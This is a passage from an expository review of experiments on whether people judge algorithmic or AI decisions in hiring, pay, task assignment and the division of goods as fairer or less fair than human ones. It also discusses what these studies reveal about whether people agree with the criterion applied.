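The third study avoids this problem, since the human and the AI both asked about work experience and judged suitability for the job. Its 318 participants imagined being a retail manager whom others in the industry either respected or looked down on. Of the respected managers, 19.3 percent chose an AI interviewer, compared with 41.4 percent of those looked down on. The managers who were looked down on also rated impartiality as slightly more important, at 4.03 against 3.74 on a five-point scale. But they had more than prejudice to worry about, since the scenario also placed them in a small, insignificant store and they felt less qualified than their rivals. Even so, almost 59 percent of them chose the human.

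### Decisions that seem to need human judgment

People's reluctance depends partly on the kind of decision. Lee (2018), in *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions*, reports a September 2016 experiment in which 228 Americans each read about one workplace decision, made by either a manager or an algorithm. They then rated how fair the decision was to the worker, from 1 to 7.

| Decision | Manager | Algorithm |
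|---|---|---|
| Assigning maintenance checks in a factory | 6.21 | 5.90 |
| Calling a café worker in at short notice | 3.96 | 3.61 |
| Choosing job applicants for interviews | 5.78 | 4.20 |
| Rating call-center staff from recordings | 6.11 | 3.39 |

Only the differences for hiring and for rating staff were statistically significant. Lee had predicted the reverse, reasoning that an unbiased machine would have its greatest advantage in these tasks because they leave the most room for human bias. Most respondents thought about competence instead, saying that an algorithm would search for keywords, miss qualities that are hard to measure, or misjudge a caller's tone.

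In the factory, respondents rated the manager and the algorithm similarly, but for different reasons. They trusted the manager's position and experience, whereas they trusted the algorithm because they saw it as unbiased and thought it treated everyone by the same rules. In the café, they objected mostly to calling someone in with a few hours' notice, whether a manager or an algorithm did it.

Respondents in 2016 were also judging the software they knew, six years before ChatGPT. Doubts about whether a program can judge tone of voice may fade as programs get better at it. But better software would not answer the objection of a parent in the kindergarten city who thinks that income should count instead of hours.

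Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020), in *When eliminating bias isn't fair*, use the term "reductionism" for people's underlying fear that an algorithm will turn them into numbers and then fail to put those numbers in context. In their first experiment, 199 participants read that a company was promoting or laying off half its workforce, and that either managers or an algorithm had chosen the people after considering "a variety of factors". On a seven-point scale, participants rated the managers' decisions 4.92 for fairness on average, and the algorithm's 4.21. They guessed that the algorithm had considered more factors than the managers, but had taken less account of leadership skills, attitude and potential.

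Those guesses matter for any experiment that changes only the allocator. The company's criterion was vague, and participants interpreted it differently for a machine than for a person. A lower rating for the algorithm may partly reflect disagreement with the criterion they imagined it using.

Newman and colleagues dealt with this in a larger experiment by varying the allocator and the factors separately. They told 1,654 employees of a private university about a new process for deciding raises, pay cuts, promotions and layoffs. Either an HR team or an HR algorithm would run it, using one of two sets of factors, which made four versions. One set was profitability, hours worked and project completion, and the other was leadership skills, attitudes toward others and potential for growth.

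Fairness ratings averaged 3.35 for the algorithm and 3.52 for the team, and 3.30 for the measurable factors and 3.58 for the personal qualities. All four averages were below the neutral midpoint of 4. What the process considered made somewhat more difference (0.18 standard deviations) than whether the algorithm or the team ran it (0.11), but both effects were small, and neither depended noticeably on the other.

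It is harder to tell whether employees who preferred personal qualities were judging the procedure or the criterion. Newman and colleagues treat the preference as a concern about accuracy, on the view that hours and profits leave out much of what an employee contributes. But changing the factors also changes what earns a raise. Someone might dislike counting hours because it is a crude measure of good work, or because they do not think long hours deserve more money. Employees rated the fairness of the process, and a low rating could reflect either reason.

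Who made the decision still mattered when the criterion was explicit. In another of the experiments, 197 students read a long list of what a performance review covered, including sales, customer surveys, overtime and a video in which employees could explain their results. The list was the same whether a manager or an algorithm did the review. The students still rated the manager higher, 4.35 against 3.87, and were more doubtful that the algorithm could put the information in context.

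Later research has not settled on one answer. In *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022) asked 1,598 people in the United States to rate the fairness of procedures for predictive policing, school admissions and placing refugees. They kept the facts behind the decision the same but varied the human's role. Participants rated a procedure fairest when a human saw a computer's prediction and always did a separate analysis, and least fair when no human could overrule the program. They gave about the same ratings when a human worked without a computer as when a human usually relied on the computer's prediction.

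Participants' beliefs about accuracy explained part of these differences. Participants did not know the outcome of any case, so they had no win or loss to react to. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach also describe research that found the opposite for some tasks. In a 2021 study by Nagtegaal, for example, public employees considered humans fairer for complex tasks and algorithms fairer for simple ones.

*Teacher or Artificial Intelligence?*, a more recent study of junior high school students, still describes the evidence as mixed. It reviews a finding that undergraduates could not reliably tell whether a person or an AI had graded their essays, but their confidence in the grades fell when they learned that it was an AI. This finding and the preferences of Wang and colleagues' job seekers in 2026 suggest that reluctance about AI was not simply a reaction to the technology of 2016.

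### Bad news from a machine

A machine may have an advantage when it delivers an unwelcome decision. Choi and Chao (2024), in *For Me or Against Me?*, based this prediction on fairness heuristic theory. Losers have more reason than winners to look into who decided, and many will conclude that a machine was at least not biased against them.

In the first of six experiments, 177 business students in Asia imagined being an intern disputing with another intern over credit for a project and a job offer. Either an HR manager with ten years' experience or an AI system trained on ten years of personnel data settled the dispute. Among students who won, fairness ratings for the manager and the AI did not differ significantly. Those who lost rated the AI's fairness 0.72 points higher than the manager's on a seven-point scale. In an experiment with 421 American adults competing for a bonus, the gap among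 losers was similar, at 0.53 points. Their higher fairness ratings for the AI were also associated with finding the refusal more acceptable.

Choi and Chao next asked participants to imagine causing a car accident at work, after which the company imposed no penalty, suspended them for three months or dismissed them. The AI's perceived fairness made its decision more acceptable only when that decision was dismissal, both in an American sample and in a larger one from other countries.

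In a behavioral study, 218 students practiced clicking on dots. All then heard that they had not performed well enough and had to do five more rounds. Some believed a research assistant had made this decision, and others believed an AI had. Students thought the AI was fairer, and students who gave higher fairness ratings went on to score better. The analysis linked the AI's perceived fairness more to its lack of emotion than to its objectivity.

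These results seem to contradict Newman and colleagues, whose participants thought layoffs by algorithm were less fair than layoffs by managers. But Newman's participants were judging a company from outside, whereas Choi and Chao's imagined losing something themselves. The studies also asked different questions. Choi and Chao asked how "fair", "impartial" and free of bias the decision-maker was, while Newman and colleagues asked how fair the process and its outcome were. A person could consistently answer that an algorithm was less biased than a manager but that its process was less fair because it overlooked something important. That would be the same combination of attitudes as in Claudy's first study.

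Choi and Chao's fairness scores are weak evidence of whether participants agreed with the criterion. Two of the three items concern bias, and an allocator can apply a poor rule without bias. The scenarios also did not specify what entitled one intern to the credit or how serious an accident had to be to justify dismissal, so participants had no definite criterion to endorse.

The last experiment tested how firmly people believe in the AI's impartiality. All 1,092 participants lost a bonus dispute decided by either a manager or an AI applying the same company rules, and one of the two AI groups also read that algorithms can learn to copy human biases. Choi and Chao conclude that this warning removed the AI's advantage over the manager, but their coding compares the warned group with the average of all three groups, not directly with the manager's group. The published coefficients imply that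 the AI led the manager by about 0.29 points without the warning and 0.16 with it. The warning therefore seems to have roughly halved the advantage, and even that estimate is uncertain.

### The same work from a person and from a machine

Responses to hypothetical scenarios may not match those of real workers. *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity* (Bai, Dai and colleagues, 2022) reports a 15-day experiment with "pickers", who collect listed goods from the shelves, in a warehouse of the Chinese retailer Alibaba. Some lists contain heavier items or require more walking, and McGill Delve's *The trust-building power of task-assignment algorithms* explains that pickers worry about unfair treatment when a manager hands out the lists.

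The researchers randomly divided 50 workers into two groups. Half received each list from a person. The other half scanned a bar code, and a device displayed a list that appeared to come from an algorithm. An algorithm actually chose the lists for both groups. According to Olin Blog (2021), the person secretly followed its assignments. The researchers made sure that the lists were equally difficult in both groups. All the workers earned an hourly wage, so working faster did not earn them more.

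Workers who received their lists from the machine rated the process as fairer by 0.94 to 1.02 standard deviations, depending on the analysis. If ratings follow a bell curve, a difference of one standard deviation means that the average worker in the machine group gave a higher rating than about 84 percent of the other group. The machine group also picked 15.56 to 17.86 percent more efficiently. The results persisted after the first day, when the novelty might have worn off, and a second field experiment with different workers confirmed the main findings.

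Fifty workers is a small sample for estimating an effect exactly, and the fairness ratings come from only 108 daily questionnaires. The productivity figures come from 4,486 completed lists, but from the same 50 people. The larger gains among workers who cared most about fairness support the explanation that fairness made people work harder. However, scanning a code also differs from collecting a list from someone, which might affect a worker's pace for other reasons. That difference cannot explain why Americans in two online experiments, who only imagined the work, also thought the algorithm was fairer.

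UCLA Anderson Review's *Startling Productivity Leap* reports that before the experiment, pickers took printed lists from a pile on a table. If so, the person handing out lists was as new as the bar code. Workers in the experiment thought the machine fairer than the person, but that may be because putting a person in charge of the pile made them suspicious, rather than because the machine reassured them.

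Fairness ratings were about one standard deviation higher when the machine assigned the lists, although it used the same rule as the person. Opinions about the rule cannot explain the gap if both groups believed that the same rule applied, but some workers probably suspected that the person gave easier lists to favorites. The experiment also did not establish whether workers agreed with spreading difficult lists evenly. A picker with a bad back might trust the machine completely and still think that younger colleagues should carry the heavy items.

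An algorithm can bring a new rule with it, as one did in an experiment in Peru. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, studied 95 legal analysts who handled 1,405 cases for the country's environmental enforcement agency. Managers assigned cases to some analysts as they saw fit, while the others received lists from an algorithm that evened out workloads and gave weight to approaching legal deadlines. About 40 percent of manager-assigned cases finished on time, and the share was around 5 percentage points lower with the algorithm. The evidence for a decline is only suggestive, with a p-value of 0.07 in one test.

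Ferreira and Cermeño León attribute the decline to knowledge that the managers had and the algorithm did not, such as which analysts wrote well or knew a particular industry. The researchers had only administrative records and did not ask the analysts about fairness. More even workloads may have pleased the analysts while slowing the work, so output cannot be used to measure acceptance. The Alibaba workers became faster when their lists stayed the same and only who appeared to assign them changed, whereas in Peru the allocator and the distribution of work changed together.

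### Lower pay from an AI manager

If people object less to a decision when a machine makes it, an employer could pay them less by having a machine set their pay. Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, tested this in a workplace they built inside the video game Minecraft. Their 382 workers, who already played the game but differed in skill, tried to make an iron pickaxe in three ten-minute rounds. After each round, a manager rated them as beginner, intermediate or advanced, which earned them a bonus of 0, 20 or 50 cents respectively.

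Some workers had a human manager, another participant who had done well in training. Others had a human manager who saw an AI's recommendations. The rest had one of two AI managers. One was rule-based and used principles that people had defined to judge how quickly workers progressed through the steps needed to make the pickaxe. The other had learned from crowdworkers' ratings of gameplay videos.

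| Manager | Rated beginner | Rated intermediate | Rated advanced | Average bonus per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 23% | 32% | 46% | 29 cents |
| Human with AI advice | 17% | 52% | 31% | 26 cents |
| Rule-based AI | 11% | 88% | 1% | 18 cents |
| Video-trained AI | 47% | 52% | 1% | 11 cents |

Workers under the rule-based AI were paid about 40 percent less than those under human managers, yet on average they rated their evaluations as equally fair and stayed about as motivated. Workers under the video-trained AI were paid about 60 percent less than those under human managers and rated fairness 0.41 lower, and their motivation also fell.

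Before starting, workers had rated their own skill on the same three levels. With a human manager, they thought an evaluation much fairer if it matched their own rating than if it was lower (an estimated gain of 0.72), and fairer still if it was higher (1.30). With the rule-based AI, these gains were smaller by 0.41 and 0.69, so how the evaluation compared with a worker's own rating affected the fairness rating only about half as much. Dong and colleagues did not find this weaker response with human managers who had AI advice or with the video-trained AI.

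Dong and colleagues suggest that people react less emotionally to a machine because they don't take its judgment as a sign of disrespect. This is plausible and fits the finding that ratings had their usual effect when a human delivered them with AI advice. But the questions workers answered after each round covered fairness and motivation, and did not directly measure whether they felt insulted.

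The ratings themselves are another possible explanation. The rule-based AI saved money mostly by almost never rating anyone advanced, and it gave the lowest rating only half as often as humans did. It was less likely than a human to rate workers above their self-ratings, but not significantly more likely to rate them below. Perceived fairness did fall with the video-trained AI, which rated nearly half its workers as beginners.

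Workers also had little to compare their bonuses with, because each had one manager and could not talk to other workers. An AI-managed worker had no obvious way to discover that human managers paid more. This was much like the position of participants in van den Bos's lottery-ticket experiment who did not know the other person's share. Workers might have reacted differently to the same AI if pay rates had been published.

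The 40 percent pay cut also had little effect on total earnings, which fell by only about 4 percent. Everyone received $7.80 for taking part, and average bonuses over three rounds came to about 87 cents under human managers and 54 cents under the rule-based AI. Most participants were young men, and the session lasted about 40 minutes. People who depend on their wages might respond differently.

The estimate for perceived fairness is also imprecise. The estimated difference between the human managers and the rule-based AI was almost exactly zero, but its 95 percent confidence interval ran from −0.33 to +0.33. The experiment therefore rules out a large drop in perceived fairness under that AI, but not a modest one.

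Workers also did not choose or approve the standard that set their pay, which differed between managers. The six fairness questions included whether the manager had applied the procedure consistently and whether the worker's performance justified the result. A worker could answer yes to both and still think that speed was a poor measure of skill, or that an intermediate worker deserved more than 20 cents.

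### What a change of allocator reveals about the criterion

Suppose that officials in the kindergarten city used to rank families by hours, and the city replaces them with a program that follows the same rule. If complaints fall, the city has some evidence that families distrusted the officials. It has learned very little about whether they think hours should count. A simple model shows why. Let a family's fairness rating be the sum of its opinion of the allocator and its opinion of the criterion:

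*rating = opinion of allocator + opinion of criterion.*

The criterion is the same before and after the change, so people's opinion of it, whether favorable or hostile, cancels out when the city subtracts the old rating from the new one. Keeping the criterion constant, as in the Alibaba warehouse, makes the comparison good evidence about the allocator, but it also means the comparison is no evidence that people approve of the criterion.

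The model fails if people infer the criterion from the allocator, as Newman's participants did when they guessed what an algorithm would count. Parents may assume that a program looks only at hours while an official also considers hardship. The change in their ratings would then partly reflect a rule change that never happened. Publishing the rule would reduce this problem if parents read and believed it.

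The model also leaves out whether the family got a place. This matters little if the same families get places under both allocators, but omitting the outcome matters a great deal in the Minecraft experiment, where the allocators gave different ratings and paid different amounts.

If people keep objecting when the allocator changes, that can still suggest that they object to the criterion. Respondents thought the café workers' short notice was unfair whether a manager or an algorithm imposed it, and their explanations confirmed that they disliked the practice itself. Without those explanations, the low scores might have meant that people distrusted both allocators.

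Both AI managers appeared in the game as a robot, with the same message that the manager was an AI program, but workers rated only one of them less fair than the human managers. Looking impartial evidently did not protect every decision from lower ratings. The two AIs differed in their standards and in how much they paid, so workers may have objected to the standard, the money or both.

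## Do people who accept an allocator share its idea of a fair distribution?

The Minecraft workers rated the fairness of their evaluations, but nobody asked them which standard they would have used. Without that question, researchers cannot tell whether people who accept an allocator also agree with its criterion. *Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024) came closer to testing this. Its participants chose a human or an algorithm to divide money they had earned, stated which division they would consider fair, and later rated the division they received.

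### Earnings from luck, effort and talent

The 192 participants, nearly all of them students, earned tokens online in three tasks. In the luck task, a virtual coin toss paid 100 tokens or nothing. In the effort task, participants had 15 seconds to count the zeros in a grid of zeros and ones, and they did this twice, earning 100 tokens for each correct count. The talent task paid 100 tokens for finding the missing piece of a pattern in a puzzle from an intelligence test. Tokens from each task would later convert to cash at their own rate, between 1 and 6 cents per token, and nobody knew yet which were worth most.

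The program then put participants in pairs, showed them what both had earned, and asked each to choose who should redistribute the tokens. If the two disagreed, a random draw determined whose choice counted. Everyone did this six times, with a new pairing each time.

The human allocator was another participant, who received a flat payment and was told to choose a fair distribution. The algorithm drew on a survey of 506 people in the United Kingdom and Germany, who had decided how to divide the tokens of imaginary pairs. For each kind of token, it could leave the tokens where they were, split them evenly or give them all to one player. It chose at random, and each option's probability was the share of respondents who had picked it. For example, when one player had 100 effort tokens and the other had none, 76.48 percent of respondents left the tokens where they were and 21.94 percent split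 them evenly, so the algorithm had the same chances of doing each. Participants knew about the survey but not about the random draws.

### Four ideals of fairness

The tokens came from three sources, so the way an allocator divides them can reveal a principle of fairness. Suppose Anna earned 100 tokens in each task and Ben earned nothing. Chugunova and Luhan consider four ideals, which would divide Anna's 300 tokens as follows.

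| Ideal | What people should keep | Tokens to split | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | An equal share of everything | Luck, talent and effort | 150 | 150 |
| Choice egalitarian | What they earned by effort, which they control | Luck and talent | 200 | 100 |
| Meritocratic | What they earned by effort or talent | Luck | 250 | 50 |
| Libertarian | Whatever they earned, even by luck | None | 300 | 0 |

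Any other pattern mixes principles and fits none of the four. For example, if the allocator splits only the talent tokens, Anna keeps everything she won on the coin toss but gives Ben half of what she earned by solving a puzzle.

### Choosing an allocator before knowing its criterion

Participants chose the algorithm in about 63 percent of cases, whereas the job applicants studied by Claudy and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues mostly wanted a human. Each person chose six times, so the 1,152 choices are not independent. But even if everyone had made the same choice every time, a majority this large among 192 people would be unlikely to arise by chance.

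Chugunova and Luhan also tested whether participants wanted to avoid a biased human. Everyone, including the human allocators, first picked which of two paintings they preferred, one by Klee or one by Kandinsky. Some participants later chose between the human and the algorithm knowing which painting their partner and the human allocator had picked, and knowing that the allocator would see this too. A human could then favor people with the same taste. Participants chose the algorithm 63.89 percent of the time with this information and 63.25 percent without it. The rate was also similar whether favoritism would help the participant (63.41 percent) or hurt them (64.63 percent).

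From this, Chugunova and Luhan infer that the algorithm's impartiality does not explain its popularity. However, the threat of bias was mild. Participants noticed it, since they rated decisions about a third of a point lower when painting preferences were known, but few can have felt seriously at risk from someone who preferred a different painter. Participants who thought it easy for humans to be unbiased were somewhat more likely to choose the human, which suggests that impartiality mattered to some of them.

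The choice of allocator is weak evidence that participants agreed with its fairness criterion, because they chose before they saw any decisions. Both descriptions promised a fair distribution without specifying what "fair" meant, but the algorithm offered the pooled opinion of several hundred people and the human that of one stranger. Chugunova and Luhan acknowledge that the algorithm was more likely to follow the most common principle. Some participants may have chosen it for that reason and not because it was a machine. A person who applied the survey results by hand would have been a useful third option.

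Chugunova and Luhan's analysis leaves open whether people with different fairness ideals preferred different allocators. They calculated whether each participant would lose tokens under the egalitarian, choice egalitarian and meritocratic ideals, and found that these losses did not predict the choice of allocator. An egalitarian and a libertarian with the same tokens and the same partner would lose the same amount under each ideal, so the analysis cannot distinguish between them. Chugunova and Luhan write that people's own fairness ideals did not determine the choice, but their result shows only that participants did not choose by calculating what they would lose under each ideal.

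Some participants may have chosen an allocator based on the criterion they expected it to use. Those who had earned more effort tokens than their partner were roughly 8 percentage points more likely to choose the human, and those with more talent tokens were roughly 11 points more likely. Having more luck tokens made no clear difference. Participants with more effort or talent tokens may have expected a person to respect what they had earned. If so, they were mistaken, because the human allocators divided every kind of token more equally than the survey respondents had.

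### How consistent people can produce an inconsistent algorithm

The algorithm decided about luck, effort and talent tokens separately, so it could mix principles even if no survey respondent did. For example, 100 respondents might each hold one ideal, with 40 libertarians, 20 meritocrats, 18 choice egalitarians and 22 egalitarians. These numbers are invented, except that 22 percent is close to the share of real respondents who split the effort tokens.

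Faced with Anna and Ben, everyone but the libertarians would split the luck tokens, which makes 60 people. The choice egalitarians and egalitarians, 40 people, would split the talent tokens, and only the 22 egalitarians would split the effort tokens. An algorithm that uses these shares as separate probabilities arrives at one of the four ideals with these chances:

- Libertarian (split nothing): 0.40 × 0.60 × 0.78 = 0.187
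- Meritocratic (split luck only): 0.60 × 0.60 × 0.78 = 0.281
- Choice egalitarian (split luck and talent): 0.60 × 0.40 × 0.78 = 0.187
- Egalitarian (split everything): 0.60 × 0.40 × 0.22 = 0.053

These probabilities add up to about 0.71. In the other 29 percent of cases, the algorithm makes a mixed decision that none of the 100 respondents would have made. The most likely mixture splits only Anna's talent tokens and has a probability of 0.40 × 0.40 × 0.78 = 0.125. Picking one respondent at random and copying all three of that person's answers would avoid these mixtures and keep the same chance of a split for each kind of token.

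In the experiment, 13 percent of the algorithm's decisions were mixed, compared with 3 percent of the human ones. The real rate was lower than in the example, probably in part because many pairs had earned equal amounts in some task, where splitting the tokens changes nothing. An earlier working paper, Chugunova and Luhan (2022), also titled *Ruled by robots*, gives 12 and 5 percent, apparently because it includes additional participants who had no choice of allocator. The two versions agree on the main results about choices and ratings. The journal, Public Choice (2025), lists a correction to the article, which anyone reusing its figures should check.

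Participants disliked the mixed decisions. After all six rounds, they saw each decision and rated its fairness and their satisfaction with it on seven-point scales. A mixed decision lowered the fairness rating by an estimated 1.38 points and the satisfaction rating by 0.78. Ending up with fewer tokens overall lowered the fairness rating less, by 0.90 points.

Although most participants had chosen the algorithm, they also rated human decisions 0.24 points fairer than the algorithm's, after adjusting for mixtures and losses. This difference is less certain, because it was only 0.12 points and not statistically significant in an analysis of all 334 people who rated decisions, including those without a choice of allocator. Chugunova and Luhan found no sign that people judged a human's mixed decisions differently from the algorithm's, but humans made only about a dozen mixed decisions.

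### Do people accept principles other than their own?

Chugunova and Luhan conclude that people tolerate a decision that departs from their own ideal, as long as it follows some recognizable principle. *Ruled by Robots* (2022), a summary from Chugunova's employer, the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, makes the stronger claim that participants were satisfied with any redistribution that followed fairness principles, and that they considered it fair even if the principles were not their own.

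The main statistical evidence comes from asking participants which division they would have considered fair. For each kind of token, the researchers calculated the difference between that division and the actual one, then tested whether larger differences went with lower fairness ratings. None of the three differences had a statistically significant effect. A difference of 100 tokens changed the rating by an estimated −0.31 points for luck tokens, −0.08 for talent tokens and +0.02 for effort tokens.

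Whether this shows tolerance depends on how the researchers calculated the difference. Suppose Cara would have given herself 50 tokens more than the allocator did, Dan would have given himself 50 fewer, and both rate the decision one point lower as a result. If the analysis uses the absolute distance, both score 50, and the results show that disagreement lowers ratings. If it keeps the signs, Cara scores +50 and Dan −50. Since they give the same rating, a straight line through their answers is flat, and disagreement appears to have no effect on ratings.

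Neither version of the paper specifies whether the researchers used a signed or an absolute difference. The working paper refers to the "overlap" between a participant's ideals and the allocator's, which could mean either. The 2024 article calls the variable a "difference", a word it also uses for variables that clearly keep their signs, such as how many more tokens a participant ended up with than the partner. When Chugunova and Luhan compare the two players' earnings in another analysis, they specify an absolute distance. The variable therefore probably keeps its sign, in which case it measures whether people received less than they thought they should, not how much they disagreed with the division. The University of Portsmouth's entry for *Ruled by robots* (2022) links to a public dataset that could show which calculation they used.

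The estimates would be weak evidence of tolerance even if the variable were an absolute distance. For luck tokens, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.84 to +0.22 points per 100 tokens, so a sizable penalty is possible. Another comparison between participants found a statistically significant penalty of 0.66 points for a difference of 100 talent tokens.

Participants may also have rated mixed decisions lower because those decisions departed from their own ideals. A mixed decision departs from all four ideals, whereas a consistent one matches the ideal of at least some participants. If the difference variable doesn't capture all of the resulting disagreement, some of the 1.38-point penalty for mixtures may reflect departures from people's own ideals, which participants supposedly tolerate. A direct test would exclude the mixtures and compare how participants rated decisions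 that followed their own ideal with how they rated decisions that followed one of the other three. If the ratings were about equal, the claim of tolerance would be much stronger.

### More than one acceptable criterion

If participants really did consider decisions fair when these followed someone else's principle, they may have been accepting the procedure, but they may instead have found several criteria acceptable. One participant in Chugunova and Luhan's working paper thought it fair that both players had received the same amount, but would also have understood if the better player had received more. Both criteria seemed reasonable to this person, who was therefore not putting up with a wrong criterion for the sake of a good procedure.

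A mother in the city that allocates kindergarten places by working hours might prefer income as the criterion but still consider working hours a sensible one. Her view is weaker than criterion agreement because she does not think working hours are the right criterion. Her acceptance does not depend on the program either, since she would accept the same decision from a committee or a clerk. But she would object if the city ranked families by surname, even if it applied that rule consistently.

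Changing the allocator can therefore help distinguish people who, like her, find several criteria acceptable from those who merely trust the procedure. Chugunova and Luhan's results slightly favour the first explanation. Participants who got the allocator they had asked for rated decisions only 0.04 points fairer than those who did not, and having a choice of allocator lowered ratings by 0.02 points. If trust in a particular allocator had led people to accept principles they disagreed with, getting that allocator should have raised their ratings. However, both estimates have a margin of error of about a quarter of a point, and participants may not have trusted either allocator much.

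People's tolerance also has limits that self-interest does not explain. Another participant gained tokens from a mixed decision, which left the coin-toss winnings alone but took some of the other player's earnings from skill and concentration. The participant called this unfair to the other player. Comments like these show how some people reasoned, but not everyone left one, so they cannot show how many reasoned that way. Surveys that ask directly about criteria are better suited to measuring that.

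Money also influenced the fairness ratings. At the end of the experiment, participants learned what each kind of token was worth and rated one of the six decisions again. The allocator and the division of tokens were the same, but participants who learned they had earned more in euros tended to raise their fairness ratings. Some apparent tolerance of a criterion may therefore be satisfaction with the payment.

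### Dividing snacks with Spliddit

Chugunova and Luhan's participants saw what the algorithm decided but not the rule it followed. Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, explained an algorithm's rule to people and then let them overrule the result. The 71 participants, in 23 groups of two to seven, divided snacks and drinks worth $1 to $5 each and kept what they received.

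The groups used Spliddit, a free website built at Carnegie Mellon University for dividing goods, rent and chores. Each participant distributed points among the items to show how much they wanted each one. A person's total is the number of points they put on the items they received. Spliddit looks for the allocation that maximizes the product of everyone's totals.

A reasonable person could reject this criterion. Suppose one way of dividing the items gives two people totals of 600 and 500, and another gives them 540 each. The products are 300,000 and 291,600, so the algorithm, which picks the larger product, chooses the unequal division. The criterion does protect people from getting almost nothing, since totals of 1,000 and 100 would have a product of only 100,000. But someone who cares most about equality would choose 540 each.

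Participants rated the fairness of their own share and of the group's result three times, from 1 to 7, starting when they first saw the result. The researchers then showed them a step-by-step explanation of the algorithm and its fairness properties, followed by a table of everyone's points and items, and asked for a second rating. Finally, participants tried out other allocations on a screen, discussed them as a group and changed the result if they wished, before giving their last ratings. Lee and colleagues report averages separately for people whose first ratings were high and low. These figures combine those averages for all 71 participants.

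| | On seeing the result | After the explanations | After a chance to change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own share | 5.38 | 5.19 | 6.00 |
| Group's result | 4.79 | 5.04 | 5.92 |

The explanations changed the averages little, and in opposite directions. Lee and colleagues conclude that explaining the algorithm's fairness properties did not by itself make the results seem fairer. They did not survey participants separately between the explanation and the table, so this conclusion is based on interviews and an earlier study by Lee and Baykal. Many participants said they understood how the algorithm worked, but the explanation alone did not make them trust it or consider its results fair.

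The table of points and items had more influence, making the result seem fairer to some people and less fair to others. One woman had received so many items that she wondered whether the other participant had given them up because of her sex, but she saw from the table that he had only wanted particular things. Fifteen people had received their first choice and tended to assume that everyone else had too. They thought the result less fair when the table showed otherwise.

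### What people objected to, and what they changed

In the interviews, 30 participants objected to uneven totals. One noticed that another group member ended with about a third as many points as the rest. Lee and colleagues caution that such counts come from a small sample and do not show how common a view is, but they indicate what people had in mind.

Some participants objected to how the algorithm measured people's wishes. A few had spread their points widely, while others had put them all on one or two items, and this affected who got what. A man whose group had used different strategies said that the choice of strategy should not have made so much difference. He was objecting to the information the algorithm used, and he could still have agreed that it should maximize the product of the totals.

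Eight participants had an idea of fairness that differed from the algorithm's criterion. One of them saw nothing wrong with the rule when he first read the explanation. After one example showed him the uneven totals it produced, he wanted an algorithm that narrowed the gap between the highest and the lowest. A survey taken before that example would have counted him as agreeing with the criterion. Another participant conceded that the result was "technically fair" but complained that he had never been able to tell the others what he wanted. He objected to having no say, and a different formula would not have changed that.

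Others stopped blaming the algorithm without endorsing its rule. Twelve participants attributed disappointing results to the points people had entered. One reasoned that anyone who felt unfairly treated had only themselves to blame, because they had chosen the values and the algorithm merely maximized them. This reasoning can lead people to accept a result, but it assumes that maximizing those values is the right goal.

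Five of the 23 groups (22 percent) changed the allocation when they had the chance. Groups generally looked for ways to help whoever had the lowest total, which is a more egalitarian criterion than the algorithm's. In discussion, participants also raised reasons that points could not express. In one group, a woman explained that she wanted a particular item for her flight, and another participant thought this gave her a real claim to it.

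The other 18 groups kept the algorithm's result, but not always because they agreed with it. Seventeen participants said they had tried alternatives and realized the original might be the best available. Eleven found it hard to go against the numbers. In one group, someone with a single item wanted to give it to a person who valued it more and was willing to take it. A third member pointed out how far the giver's total would fall, and the group left the allocation alone. Seven people found it difficult to say they were unhappy because their points suggested they had done well.

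Fairness ratings rose in this last phase, and Lee and colleagues report that all the groups came to see the allocation as fair, whether or not they had changed it. In the groups that kept it, the outcome and the algorithm's criterion stayed the same, so neither can directly explain the higher ratings. Having the power to overrule the algorithm may have raised them. The conversation may also have helped, since 26 participants valued being acknowledged by the others, much as the students in Lind, Kanfer and Earley's experiment valued having a say even when it came too late to affect the decision. Or trying out alternatives may have convinced people that the algorithm's criterion worked better than they had thought. The study cannot separate these explanations, because every group went through the phases in the same order and no comparison group discussed the allocation without the power to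 change it.

The high final ratings apply to an algorithm that people could overrule. A group that moved items to even out the totals could consider its result fair because it had departed from the algorithm's criterion. Snacks were also fairly easy to reallocate, because people wanted different ones and a swap could suit both sides. The kindergarten families all want the same thing, so if the city let the family with 58 hours try other lists on a screen, the family would find that every list with its child on it left out another child. That might help the parents accept the shortage of places, but it would give them no reason to think that hours should decide who goes without.

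## Which criteria do people endorse when asked directly?

Whether parents leave a list alone reveals little about who they think should get a place. Researchers can learn more about people's criteria by showing them a rule, or a division that follows one, and asking whether it is right. They have done this with criteria for dividing goods among individuals, like the snacks in the Spliddit experiment. They have also done it with criteria for programs that predict who is qualified or ill, which require the program to treat groups such as men and women equally in some measurable way.

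### Fair shares and envy

Hosseini, Kavner and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division*, asked 150 online workers in the United States and Canada to imagine being one of four pirates sharing ten pieces of treasure. Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, reuse the answers and print a sample question. In that question, the ten items are worth $236 to the participant, who gets a trophy worth $43 and a jacket worth $30. Whether this $73 share is fair depends on the criterion.

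| Criterion | What it requires for this pirate | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Fair share (proportionality) | At least a quarter of the total value | Met, since a quarter is $59 |
| Envy-freeness | Nobody else's share is worth more to this pirate | Not met if someone else has the stone bust, diamond and radio, worth $101 |
| Envy-freeness up to one item | Any envy disappears if the pirate ignores one item in the other share | Met even then, since without the diamond that share is worth $63 |
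| Fair share up to one item | One more item would bring the share up to a quarter | A pirate with only the $20 map would pass, since adding the trophy makes $63 |
| Maximin share | At least as much as the pirate could guarantee by sorting the items into four piles and taking the worst | Met, since the best guarantee is $55 |

Envy-freeness is stricter than fair share. If no other share is worth more to me than mine, then mine is worth at least the average of the four, which is a quarter of the total. But the pirate with $73 has a fair share and still envies the $101 share. Neither criterion can always be met. If two pirates find a single diamond, for example, one of them gets nothing. Computer scientists devised the "up to one item" versions because some division always satisfies them, at least when the value of a share is the sum of its items, so it matters whether people find these weaker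 criteria good enough.

Hosseini and colleagues split the participants into five groups of 30 and gave each person ten divisions to judge. They avoided asking whether a share was "fair", because people might understand the word differently. Three groups said whether they found their share acceptable. The other two chose to keep their share or swap with another pirate, and the researchers counted keeping it as a judgment that it was fair.

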